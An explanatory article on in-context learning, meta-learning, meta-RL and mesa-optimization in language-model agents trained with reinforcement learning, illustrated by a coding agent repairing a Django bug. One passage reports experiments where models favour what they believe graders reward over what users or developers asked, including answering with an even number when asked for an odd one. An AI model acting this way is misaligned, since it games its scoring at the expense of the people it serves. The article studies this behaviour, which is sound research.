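# In-context learning, meta-learning and mesa-optimization: four claims about language models trained by reinforcement learning

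## What is fixed and what changes when a trained language model works on a task

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To produce writing, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In pre-training, developers first train the network to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. Many then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and an algorithm changes the network to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

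Models that have gone through both stages often correct themselves in the middle of a task. For example, a model may write a program that crashes, read the crash report, and then write a program that runs. Researchers have several names for what may be happening, including in-context learning, meta-learning, in-context reinforcement learning and mesa-optimization. These names stand for different claims, some much easier to establish than others. The differences between the claims depend on which parts of the system can change during a task.

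### Weights, activations and context

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. Once training stops, the weights stay the same, however many tasks the model does.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes when it turns the text into next-token probabilities. They depend only on the weights and the text so far, and the network computes new ones for each new token. Software that runs these models usually stores the activations for earlier tokens to save work, but it could recompute them from the same weights and text.

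The context is the text of the instructions and the task, everything the model has written so far, and every result a tool has returned. It grows as the model works, up to a limit of 2,048 tokens for GPT-3 and hundreds of thousands or more for later systems. When a session ends, the context is lost unless someone saves it. A model that keeps notes in a file can use them in a later session only if the file's text enters the new context.

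A model can get the same guidance from its context or from its weights. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model with 72 billion weights, to repair bugs in real software. Before this training, it solved about 11% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of such bugs. Its main problem was that it wrote commands in a format the surrounding program could not read. To collect better attempts, the researchers added a worked demonstration to the context, which showed how to run a script that printed prime numbers incorrectly, find the fault, correct it and run the script again. They kept the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests, trained the model on them and removed the demonstration. The retrained model solved about 20% of the problems, with its guidance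 on format now coming from the weights instead of the prompt.

### A coding agent repairs a bug

In this field, an agent is a language model plus a program that runs the commands the model writes and adds their output to the model's context. Coding agents are the most familiar kind. OpenAI (2025) said it trained the model behind its agent Codex with RL on real coding tasks, partly so that the model would run tests repeatedly until they passed.

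Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, give a small case that can serve as an example throughout. The task was a bug in Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites. The repaired code had to raise an error whenever a certain argument was of the wrong type. The agent's first patch checked the type only when the argument counted as "true", and since Python counts an empty list as false, an empty list slipped past the check. A test that expected the error failed. With the output of the failed test in its context, the model changed the condition so that it excluded only a missing argument, and the same test passed. (In this system a second model had written the test, and the surrounding program ran it. In simpler agents one model does all of this.)

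The model's weights did not change between the first patch and the second. The context grew to include the first patch and a test report, and the network computed different activations from the longer text. The second patch was better than the first because of these changes in the context and activations.

### Policy, episode and reward

In RL, the policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened so far. For a coding agent, the policy is the language model, an action is a command, and "everything that has happened so far" is the context. Golubev and colleagues write the policy as π(a | h), where a is the next action and h is the history of earlier actions and observations. The model's weights determine π. Because the model writes one token at a time, the probability of a whole command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

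An episode is one complete attempt. In their set-up, it starts with a bug report and ends when the model issues a "submit" command or runs out of turns. The episode's score, called the reward, is 1 if the final patch passes a set of validation tests and 0 if it does not, minus a penalty for long attempts. In the first stage of training, the penalty began after ten turns and reached 1 at forty, so a successful repair that took 25 turns earned 0.5. Apart from the penalty, the score depends only on the final patch, which is why researchers call this kind of training outcome-based. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, describe the all-or-nothing test reward as a standard recipe for software agents, but object that it gives a nearly correct patch no more credit than a useless one. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) starts from the same arrangement, with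 a single reward at the end of the interaction.

The training step compares attempts at the same problem with one another. For each problem Golubev and colleagues let the current model make ten attempts. They scored each one, subtracted the average score of the ten and divided by the standard deviation, which gives a number known as the advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

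Suppose three of the ten attempts succeed and no length penalty applies. The average is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.46, so each success has an advantage of about +1.53 and each failure about −0.65. The algorithm then changes the weights to make the tokens in the successful attempts more probable in the contexts where the model wrote them, and the tokens in the failed attempts less probable. A limit on the size of each change keeps the new policy close to the old one. In this study, the share of benchmark problems the model solved on a single try rose from about 20% to 39% over the RL phase.

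In this step, every token the model writes in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the Django repair had been one of the successful attempts in such a group, training would have reinforced the faulty first patch along with the good second one, as well as the whole pattern of writing a patch, getting an error and revising. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (Su, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) explains that text from the environment, such as the error message, enters the context but gets no probability in the calculation, so training adjusts how the model responds to an error message and not how well it predicts one.

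The method also works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. When all ten attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Su and colleagues point out that the group then contributes nothing to the change in the weights. The same is true when all ten succeed.

### The model does not normally see its reward

In the procedure above, the reward score is used after the episode has ended, to calculate changes to the weights for future episodes. The score never enters the context, so the model does not receive it as a dog receives a biscuit after a trick. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* compares training to breeding instead. A breeder who breeds only the dogs that sit on command will in time have dogs that sit, even though no dog was given anything for sitting. An earlier essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater",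 because "reward" suggests a thing to want.

Test results that the agent reads while working are easy to mistake for the reward, but designers often keep the two separate. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained models on programming-contest problems with two sets of tests. The results of the public tests went into the context, and the model could use them for its next attempt. The private tests helped determine the reward, and their results stayed out of the context, partly because a model could otherwise copy the expected outputs from the feedback into its answer. The system of Tao and colleagues also hides from the agent the official verdict that sets the reward. The test feedback and the verdict can disagree badly, and a patch can pass the test in the context but receive no reward. When an untrained model wrote the tests, their feedback lowered the share of bugs that the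 repair agent resolved from 61.2% to 57.3%. Tests by a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised it to 65.3%.

Some systems are exceptions, such as decision transformers, which take a desired score as part of their input. And a model that never sees its reward can still contain information about how its developers assign rewards, since training data includes plenty of text about graders and tests. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, report that a model asked by a user for a random odd number answered 4 because a stray block of text in the context indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. They also trained pairs of copies of a model on invented documents. The two copies' documents made opposite claims about which coding style graders reward, and said that the user or the developer preferred the other style. During one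 RL run at OpenAI, in versions of the model without safety training, the copies increasingly chose the style that their documents said graders reward. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* correctly describes the mechanism of ordinary RL training, but it goes too far in concluding that, because the model does not see the reward, a goal acquired in training will be something other than getting more reward.

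### The outer loop and the inner loop

There are therefore two processes of change, one inside the other. The outer loop is training, which changes the weights, and the inner loop is any adaptation that happens while the weights stay fixed. Brown and colleagues described pre-training this way and called the inner loop "in-context learning". *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes the inner loop as adaptation within a single context, such as one document, and the outer loop as learning across many contexts. In the kind of system the paper discusses, the inner process takes place only in the network's memory or activations.

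The two loops run at very different speeds. In the first stage of the study by Golubev and colleagues, one round of the outer loop covered 300 problems with ten attempts each, or 3,000 episodes of up to forty turns. The system scored all of these episodes before updating the weights, which it did between two and eight times per round across the two stages' settings. So even during training, the weights stayed fixed throughout each episode, and an agent that recovered from an error on its twelfth turn was using the same weights as on its first.

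### Four claims about the agent

People who discuss agents like the one that repaired Django tend to make four claims about them, often without distinguishing one claim from another.

- The adaptation claim: with its weights fixed, the agent writes a better second patch because the test report is in its context.
- The meta-learning claim: training over many varied repair tasks produced or strengthened this ability to use test reports, because attempts that used them scored higher.
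- The RL-algorithm claim: the agent adapts by using passes and failures in its context as reward-like feedback that makes the successful kind of edit more likely, as an RL algorithm does.
- The internal-objective claim: the agent selects among possible patches by how well they score on an objective represented inside the network.

The Django episode is consistent with all four claims but proves none of them. Testing even the adaptation claim requires a comparison, because a second try without the test report might also have succeeded. The meta-learning claim is about how the weights were trained, which no single episode can reveal. It is also looser than what specialists mean by meta-RL, in which designers deliberately train an agent on families of tasks whose details it has to discover by acting. The other two claims are about the computation that produced the patch, and a transcript of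 commands and outputs gives only indirect evidence of that computation.

Much of the confusion comes from vocabulary. The sentence "the agent learned to optimize for passing tests" can mean three things. It may mean that RL changed the weights until the agent's patches passed more often, a fact about the outer loop that anyone can check against a benchmark. It may mean that the agent learned what the tests required by reading the test reports during one episode. Or it may mean that the network contains some representation of "the tests pass" and searches for edits that would make them pass. A speaker can defend the sentence in the first sense and then draw conclusions as if it were true in the third.

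"Learning" can mean a change in a model's weights or an improvement in its performance as the context grows. Brown and colleagues plotted "in-context learning curves" for GPT-3, which rise as the context holds more examples, and noted that the weights stay the same along the curve. They left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognizes one from its training.

"Optimizer" and "objective" have the same double use, so *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced separate terms. The base optimizer is the training algorithm, which searches through possible weights, and the base objective is what training scores the model on, in RL generally the expected reward. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself runs an optimization process, and its mesa-objective is what it uses to choose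 its outputs. Not every trained model is a mesa-optimizer. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which holds water in very well because a designer searched for a shape that would, although the cap itself does no searching. Similarly, a coding agent could in principle write patches that reliably pass tests without running a search of its own, because training did all the searching beforehand.

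## Adaptation within the context

The adaptation claim is the easiest of the four to test, because it concerns only what a model does and not how it came to do it. Take a model with fixed weights, a task x and a context C. The claim is true of that model and task if the model's outputs change because of what C contains. To find out, an experimenter runs the same weights on the same task with C, and again with a substitute context C′. Since the outputs vary from run to run, the experimenter repeats both runs many times and compares the averages:

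effect of the context = average score with C − average score with C′

The meaning of the result depends on the choice of C′. An empty context is the simplest substitute, but it removes everything at once. For the Django repair, a better experiment would give the agent its second try under three conditions: with the real test report, with no report, and with an equally long report from an unrelated test. If the patches were correct equally often in all three, the extra try alone would explain the improvement. To show that the report's content mattered, the patches would have to be correct more often with the real report than under either of the other conditions.

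Tao and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that test feedback helped or hurt their repair agent depending on which model wrote the tests. Both effects count as adaptation, since the claim does not require the context to help.

### A narrow and a broad definition of in-context learning

Researchers usually call this kind of adaptation "in-context learning", but they use the term in two senses, one much broader than the other. *When Context Sticks* (2026) takes the narrow sense from Brown and colleagues' work on GPT-3 and a later survey. In this sense, the model learns a task from a few demonstrations in its context. A typical prompt holds several film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", and then a new review for the model to label.

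Even within the narrow definition, people use the term "in-context learning" loosely. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as a new type of learning, alongside supervised and reinforcement learning. In the next paragraph, the book explains that the examples activate the right part of the knowledge already in the model's parameters, which is closer to looking something up than to learning it.

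Lampinen and colleagues favor a much broader definition. They count any case in which the context non-trivially lowers the loss on later predictions, where the loss is the penalty for giving a low probability to what actually comes next. "Non-trivially" means that the best possible policy that can see the earlier observations does better than the best policy that sees only the current observation and its position in the sequence. Including position rules out a system that always recites the same ten words, since it needs to know only which word it has reached.

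Their smallest example is a memory task, in which a model must reproduce an item after a delay. A model trained on this task can store and reproduce items that it never met in training, though the task hardly looks like learning. The definition also covers much ordinary language use. In "Boys who Fred chases feed cats", the plural subject makes "feed" a better prediction than "feeds", and simple neural networks of the early 1990s could already use this. Following instructions, playing a role and continuing a series of numbers also count. *Nested Learning* (2025) also prefers the most general sense, and objects that later work formalized the idea only for transformers (the type of network behind most language models) trained to predict the next token.

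The adaptation claim requires only the broad definition of in-context learning. It is then true of practically every language model in use, so it is not very informative about any of them. An agent that reads a test report is not doing in-context learning under the narrow definition, because it has not been given a set of worked examples.

### How a fixed forecaster comes to look like a learner

Improvement with more context is weaker evidence than it seems that a model contains a learning procedure. In 2020, the alignment researcher Abram Demski gave an example that shows why, during an online dispute over whether such improvement is a sign of mesa-optimization.

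If a place is usually sunny and its rain always lasts exactly two days, a system trained to predict its weather will learn to forecast rain after one rainy day and sun after two. The system's forecast depends on recent weather, but few people would say that it learns anything from a rainy day.

If rainy spells vary in length, so that rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely, the trained system forecasts more rain after a single rainy day. Someone could describe this as learning the "rainy" task from one example. If spells also become more likely to continue the longer they last, the system's forecasts during a wet spell improve with each further rainy day, even though its weights are frozen. A graph of this improvement would look like the learning curves that Brown and colleagues drew for GPT-3.

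Finally, the patterns may change over time. For some months rain and sun alternate, then long spells become more likely to end than short ones, then a cycle of two wet days and one dry day sets in. To forecast well, the system has to work out from recent days which pattern currently holds. It now resembles a general-purpose learner, although at every stage it has been a fixed rule that turns a history into a probability.

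A small calculation shows how such a rule can produce a learning curve without itself changing. Suppose there are only two patterns, equally likely at the start. In the settled pattern, tomorrow's weather matches today's with probability 0.9, and in the changeable pattern with probability 0.1. The forecaster weighs the two patterns by how well each fits the days so far. At first it gives a match a probability of 0.5. After one match, the settled pattern has a probability of 0.9, so the forecast for another match is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After two matches, the forecast rises to about 0.89.

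If the same forecaster moves to a town where it rains every third day, the rule fails. The weather there changes on two days out of three, so the forecaster comes to favour the changeable pattern and predicts a change every day. It is wrong one day in three, even after ten years of data. A forecaster that discovered the three-day cycle without having been built to consider it would be doing something this one cannot.

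Demski saw no sharp distinction between the two. When the patterns are varied enough, it may be easier for training to produce a general way of adapting than a separate mechanism for each pattern. But the example does show that an experiment has to test whether the model can pick up a pattern that training did not supply, since a rising curve alone is not enough.

### Recognizing a task and learning a new mapping

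Experiments on language models have mostly studied this question by changing the labels in few-shot prompts. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 examples from classification and multiple-choice data sets, replacing each correct label with one drawn at random from the same set of labels. A rave review might be labelled "negative", for example. They tested six models, ranging from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, and used two methods of extracting an answer from each. They used 26 data sets, but ran the largest models on only six of them.

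The random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all the set-ups, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Performance mostly remained well above the level with no examples. Other changes to the examples had larger effects. Swapping the example texts for unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels reduced it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label directly.

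So the adaptation claim was true of these models. They learned from the examples what sort of text to expect, which labels were available and how to lay out the answer. The pairing of reviews with labels came from pre-training rather than from the examples, since the models already connected an enthusiastic review with the word "positive".

The averages hide some exceptions, such as a model with 6 billion weights that lost nearly 14 points on a set of sentences about finance. Random labels are also a mild test, because with two classes about half of them are still correct, and the wrong ones do not form a rival rule that a model could follow.

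*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls the two possibilities task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the example inputs and labels, and it would answer the same way if someone shuffled the labels among the inputs. In task learning, it picks up a new mapping from the pairs themselves. Changing the labels should affect the two differently, as the table shows for a task with two classes. Accuracy means agreement with the true labels or, in the last row, with the meaningless words that stand for them.

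| Labels in the examples | Accuracy if the model only recognizes the task | Accuracy if the model learns the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | High | High |
| Random | High | About 50% |
| Flipped (every "positive" becomes "negative" and the reverse) | High | Near 0% |
| Meaningless words or digits | About 50% | High |

Pan and colleagues ran the correct, random and meaningless conditions on 16 data sets with three families of models. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat regardless of model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, beat guessing by about 10 points after eight examples. When the labels were digits, reassigned in every prompt, small models did poorly and large ones improved with more examples. After 16 examples, the largest models in the GPT-3 family and Meta's OPT family did as well with digits as with correct labels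 in plain English.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested models on flipped labels, with 16 examples per class. Small models kept answering as if the labels were normal. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% accuracy to 22.5% when all the labels were flipped, so it was mostly following the reversed rule. A perfect reversal would have given 9.7%. The original GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion weights, fell only to about the level of guessing. Together with Pan and colleagues' result, this suggests that learning an arbitrary mapping is easier than overriding a familiar one, since the largest GPT-3 model could do only the first.

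Training after pre-training also affected how the models adapted. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM, a Google model, with versions given instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. The tuned models were better at learning labels like "foo" and "bar" but worse at following flipped ones. With every label flipped, their accuracy on the original labels stayed at or above chance, while an untuned PaLM's fell to 31%. Instruction tuning is not RL, so the result does not transfer directly to coding agents, but it shows that later training can strengthen one kind of adaptation and weaken another in the same model.

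### What later studies find

Pan and colleagues conceded that what they counted as task learning in their test could be an advanced form of recognition. A model that learns to write "1" for enthusiastic reviews may still be relying on a concept of enthusiasm from pre-training, and only the name of the answer may be new.

Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, tried to close this gap by replacing some of the words in the inputs according to a secret code, so that "love" might become "today" everywhere it appeared. In the control, each occurrence of "love" became a different random word, so there was no code to learn. Both versions altered the same words, so a model could guess equally well from the unchanged words in either one. Any advantage with the consistent code therefore had to come from learning the code in context.

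The consistent code gave an advantage, though usually a small one. After 20 examples, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights judged Amazon reviews correctly 64.7% of the time in the control condition and 72.3% with the consistent code. After 50 examples, it scored 72.5% and 82.6%. Across four models and four data sets, accuracy was higher with the consistent code in 13 of the 16 combinations, by between 0.2 and 9.5 points. The gap was no larger for a 70-billion-weight model. This is better evidence of new learning than the results with digit labels, because the models could not have learned the code in advance, but it also suggests that most of their accuracy on such tasks comes from other sources.

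Work on flipped labels has given mixed results. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights on up to eight flipped examples. One Llama model classified film reviews with 92.4% accuracy when it had no examples. After eight flipped ones, 51.6% of its answers followed the flipped labels, which is close to chance, so the examples had disrupted the old mapping without teaching the model the new one. The paper's headline result, that models override the meaning of labels in exactly 0% of cases, is not evidence of how models behave, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its reverse, which is impossible.

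Eight examples may be too few. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model could adopt flipped labels for financial sentiment, but needed substantially more examples to do so than to adopt a persona. But *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that the Llama and Falcon models it tested usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones, even when the context held as many examples as the set-up allowed.

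The type of task matters too. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with little more than a billion weights learned flipped labels on one family of tasks, which included sorting hateful posts from harmless ones. However, it measured how much the examples improved a model's score, and a model that starts with a low score can improve a lot and still end up near chance. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), the task was to decide whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. Models given only examples in the context did badly, and models whose weights had been adjusted on such examples did much better.

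Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, avoided familiar concepts almost entirely. They drew a line at some angle across a grid of number pairs and labelled the pairs on one side "Baz" and those on the other side "Rud". Llama 3 with 8 billion weights classified new pairs about equally well whether it saw the examples in its context or was trained further on them. Its mistakes in context showed an initial bias towards a line at 45 degrees, as if the question were which number was larger, and some of this bias remained after 200 examples of each class.

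In one variant, the examples strictly alternated between the two labels. The model then ignored the numbers and answered every query with the next label in the alternation, much as Demski's forecaster would after a few weeks of alternating rain and sun. A model can therefore adapt to its context systematically and still learn the wrong pattern from it.

The experiments show that models use both processes. They rely mostly on recognition for familiar tasks, but they can also learn new mappings, although associations from training still bias the result. Most of the recent studies used models with fewer than 30 billion weights, and the larger models in the earlier studies date from 2023 or before. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how easily today's largest models could unlearn a familiar label.

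### What the coding agent needs in order to use an error message

If the comparison with an irrelevant report came out as expected, the Django agent would count as adapting. But this kind of adaptation may require only conditioning on an observation. A failed test is part of the history from which the policy computes its next action. Similarly, a driver who stops at a red light has not learned anything about driving, because she already knew how to respond to the light.

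The model could easily have made the repair by recognizing a familiar mistake. Python treats an empty list as false, which is a well-known source of bugs, and a model trained on a lot of code has had many chances to learn both the mistake and the usual fix. The test report showed that the expected error had not appeared, and that clue would have been enough for the model to recognize the mistake and write the second patch. The transcript does not prove that this is all that happened, but it gives no reason to assume more.

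A clearer case of learning requires the context to contain something that the weights could not. Suppose a company's private framework arbitrarily requires every function whose name ends in a vowel to return its results in reverse order. An agent fails several tests, works out the rule from the test reports and then gets a new function right on its first try. To rule out a lucky guess, an experimenter could change the rule to names ending in a consonant and see whether the agent follows the new rule. As a control, the experimenter could supply reports that fit no rule, like the inconsistent code in the cipher experiments. Lampinen and colleagues would also test how flexibly the agent can use what it has learned, for instance whether it can state the rule in words or apply it to a different kind of problem.

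*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a large test along these lines. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing material that models were unlikely to have seen in training, such as the legal system of a fictional country or a new programming language, and 1,899 tasks that depend on it. A model tested without the contexts solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. Given the contexts, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Those scores are from February 2026, and newer models may do better.

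The drop to below 1% very directly demonstrates the adaptation claim, since almost all of the success depended on the context. Whether it demonstrates learning in the stricter sense depends on the task. In most tasks the context states the rules, so the model acquires new facts but uses a skill it already had, following a manual. The benchmark's hardest category requires more, because the model has to find a law in experimental data or work out how a simulated environment behaves. The average success rate in that category was 11.8%.

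### Whether "learning" is the right word

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their broad definition may seem to make the word "learning" meaningless. To defend it, they start from a claim they expect most people to accept, that a model has learned something if it is given a truly new definition in its context and then uses it to answer questions correctly. They argue that it is a small step from there to saying that a model also learns when it uses earlier sentences to work out which new character a pronoun refers to.

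*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) also offers a mathematical argument on this side. It shows that for a transformer block, processing a query with a context is equivalent to processing it without the context but with slightly different weights in one part of the block. In this sense, the context does what a small training update would do, though the stored weights do not change. Whether the update resembles gradient descent, the procedure used in training, is a further question. But the equivalence applies as much to a prompt that settles whether "bank" means a river's edge as to one that teaches an invented language, so it cannot distinguish learning from merely using information.

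Min and colleagues, however, point out that their models do not learn the task if learning is strictly defined as capturing the relation between inputs and labels in the examples. The models do about as well when the labels are random. They add that the models do learn if the definition includes adapting to the format and the kind of text, and so making better predictions.

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, also comes down on both sides. Mathematically, the paper argues, in-context learning fits the definition of learning. In large-scale experiments that tried to account for memorization and the wording of prompts, though, the models had limited success with unseen tasks, and their accuracy varied between tasks that were formally similar. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* concludes that models deduce patterns from regularities in the prompt, and that this is not a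 robust way to learn.

Another objection is that learning should last, and what a model picks up in its context is normally lost when the session ends. Confavreux and colleagues treat in-context learning as a learning algorithm, but they note that the points on their in-context "learning" curves come from separate prompts of increasing length rather than from a single system changing over time. They call their use of the phrase "learning dynamics" a useful abuse of notation.

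Much of this disagreement is about whether "learning" requires better performance, new content or a lasting change. The Django agent may well perform better, but the change does not last. Whether it gains new content depends on whether its training had already supplied the fix. This does not settle whether the agent treats a failed test as a kind of punishment. Answering that would require experiments that alter the rewards in the context.

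## Meta-learning: training that produces the adaptation

Suppose an experiment confirmed that the Django agent uses its test reports. The agent might have learned to do this from pre-training, since the web has many examples of programmers who read an error message and then fix their code. It might also have learned it from RL, or from both.

The meta-learning claim, that training strengthened the ability because adapting raised the score, is about causes, so nobody can confirm it by watching one trained model adapt. The evidence has to come from models with different training. Let A(θ) stand for the effect of the context on the average score of a model with weights θ. Then:

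effect of training on adaptation = A(θ after the training) − A(θ after a control training)

The simplest control is to test the same model before and after training. This comparison shows whether the training made a difference, but not why. For example, RL on coding tasks might mainly teach a model to write commands that the surrounding program can read, and a model whose commands work can make more use of every error message. A stricter control would train a copy of the model on the same tasks, with the same amount of practice and the same kind of context, but use a score that adapting could not raise.

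### The meta-RL objective

Meta-RL builds the reason for adapting into the training score. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, set out a form of it that later work on language models follows. Slightly simplified, the training looks for the weights θ that maximize

J(θ) = E [ R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ ], where M ~ p(M) and a ~ π(a | h; θ)

- M is a task, such as finding the exit of one particular maze, and p(M) is a probability distribution over tasks. The training program draws a new M for each trial and does not tell the agent which one it drew.
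- A trial is a series of n episodes on the same M. The agent goes back to the start each time, but the maze keeps its layout.
- R₁ to Rₙ are the total rewards of the n episodes. (Duan and colleagues also give later rewards slightly less weight.)
- π(a | h) is the policy, as before, but the history h now goes back to the start of the trial and so includes the earlier episodes and their rewards.
- E is the average over tasks and over chance. The outer loop changes the weights θ only between trials.

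No single fixed behaviour does well under this objective if different tasks need different strategies. The agent has to work out from h which task it faces, and it does better if it does so early, because later episodes count towards the total.

In an invented example, each task has two buttons, and each episode allows one press. Button A always gives a reward of 0.6. Button B gives 1 in half of the tasks and nothing in the other half. A is the better choice over a single episode because B averages only 0.5. Over three episodes, pressing A every time gives a total of 1.8. Trying B first and then staying with the better button averages 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 2.1. Training on the three-episode total therefore favours exploring, while training on each episode separately discourages it.

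### RL²: a network with nothing learned beforehand

Duan and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries a set of activations called its hidden state from one step to the next. At each step it received the current observation, its last action, the reward for that action and a signal showing whether the episode had ended. An ordinary coding agent, by contrast, does not receive its reward as input. The hidden state persisted between episodes but was reset at the start of each trial. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the changes to the weights as slow learning and the changes in the hidden state as fast adaptation, although the same network does both.

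One family of tasks was bandit problems, in which an agent has a limited number of pulls on the arms of a slot machine. Each arm pays out with its own fixed probability, which the agent does not know. With ten arms and 100 pulls, random choice earned 49.9 on average, the trained network earned 83.5, and the Gittins index, a method people designed for such problems, earned 82.8. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned less than the Gittins index, 438.9 compared with 463.7. When the researchers trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, it did as well as that method, so the network could represent a better strategy than RL had found.

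They also trained a network to find a target in small mazes from images, with two episodes in each maze. In new mazes, its average successful path fell from 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second. Its success rate rose only from 99.3% to 99.6%, so an experimenter who counted only successes would have seen almost no adaptation. The paths got no shorter after the second episode, averaging between 42 and 44 steps in episodes three to five.

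The causal evidence here is unusually clean because the networks started from random weights, so the ability must have come from the RL and not from pre-training. Duan and colleagues did not train a comparison network on single-episode rewards, so the experiments don't show which features of the training were necessary. The maze figures also come from the best of several runs, and results differed greatly between runs.

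### Three uses of the word

Researchers use "meta-learning" for at least three things:

- **A training design meant to produce adaptation.** RL² is an example, since its designers chose the tasks, the history and the reward so that adapting would pay.
- **Adaptation that arises as a by-product.** Brown and colleagues used the word for the pre-training of GPT-3. Picking up a document's patterns along the way helps a network predict the next token, so adapting improved the score even though no one had set out to reward it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, draw the same contrast between a dedicated meta-training phase and in-context learning that emerges from the pre-training data.
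- **A learned rule for updating weights.** Here one system learns how to adjust the weights of another, in place of a hand-written training algorithm. Duan and colleagues set RL² apart from this line of work. (A system that improves another system's learning in this way is a meta-optimizer, which is not the same as a mesa-optimizer.)

The meta-learning claim covers adaptation whether the designers intended it or it arose as a by-product. It does not cover learned update rules, because those change the weights during adaptation. On this reading, the claim is very plausible for the pre-training of any large language model. For a model like the Django agent, it is still an open question how much RL added.

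### Whether ordinary RL qualifies

Ordinary RL on language models scores each episode separately, as Golubev and colleagues did with their software agent. This training can still reward gathering information. An agent with forty turns isn't told at first which file contains the fault. If it uses three turns to run tests, the results can improve the patch that earns the reward. In the meta-RL objective, this is a trial of one long episode (n = 1).

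The number of episodes depends partly on how the designers define an episode. Gehring and colleagues counted all of their model's attempts at a programming problem as one episode, but someone else could have described them as a trial of several episodes. Under either description, the meta-learning claim depends on whether information from early actions can raise a later score.

But RL can also raise the score without improving adaptation, by making the first attempt better. A model that has practised on thousands of bugs may write the correct patch straight away and gain no more from test reports than it did before. Or RL may make visible an ability that pre-training had already produced. If a model cannot yet format its commands, like the one Golubev and colleagues started with, experimenters cannot see how well it uses feedback. They can check for this by trying to get the same improvement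 from the model as it was before RL, using better instructions or a worked demonstration. If that succeeds, RL has made an existing ability more reliable, which is a much weaker result than creating one.

The gain from RL in that study fits all of these explanations, because it measures a single try at each problem.

### Level and slope

To distinguish a better first attempt from better adaptation, we need the success rate on each of several successive attempts at the same task, with the earlier attempts in the context. The numbers in this table are invented.

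| Share of tasks solved at each attempt | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Gain from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 20% | 23% | 25% | 26% | 6 points |
| Model A after RL | 45% | 48% | 50% | 51% | 6 points |
| Model B after RL | 22% | 35% | 46% | 54% | 32 points |

RL raised the level of model A and the slope of model B. On the usual benchmark, which counts one attempt, A looks far better and B looks almost untouched by its training. Only B's results support the claim that RL strengthened adaptation from one attempt to the next. (A might still have become better at adapting within an attempt, which this table cannot show.)

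Many studies report cumulative success, the share of tasks that the model has solved at least once so far, which rises even if the model ignores its earlier attempts. A model that solves any task with probability 0.2 and starts afresh each time will have solved 20%, 36%, 49% and 59% of tasks after one, two, three and four attempts. A steep cumulative curve may therefore show only that the model varies its attempts. A model that already solves 95% of tasks at the first attempt has little room to improve, so its curve will be nearly flat.

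### LaMer: reward that reaches back to earlier attempts

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied the RL² idea to language models with a method called LaMer. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on four text-based tasks:

- Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, on a 6 × 6 board with two boxes
- Minesweeper, on a 6 × 6 board with three hidden mines
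- Webshop, a simulated online shop in which the agent must find a product that matches a description
- ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores

A trial in LaMer has up to three episodes and ends early if the model succeeds. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a new plan. The reflection and the record of the failed attempt go into the context for the next episode, which starts from the same position.

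The score for an action then takes in the episodes that follow:

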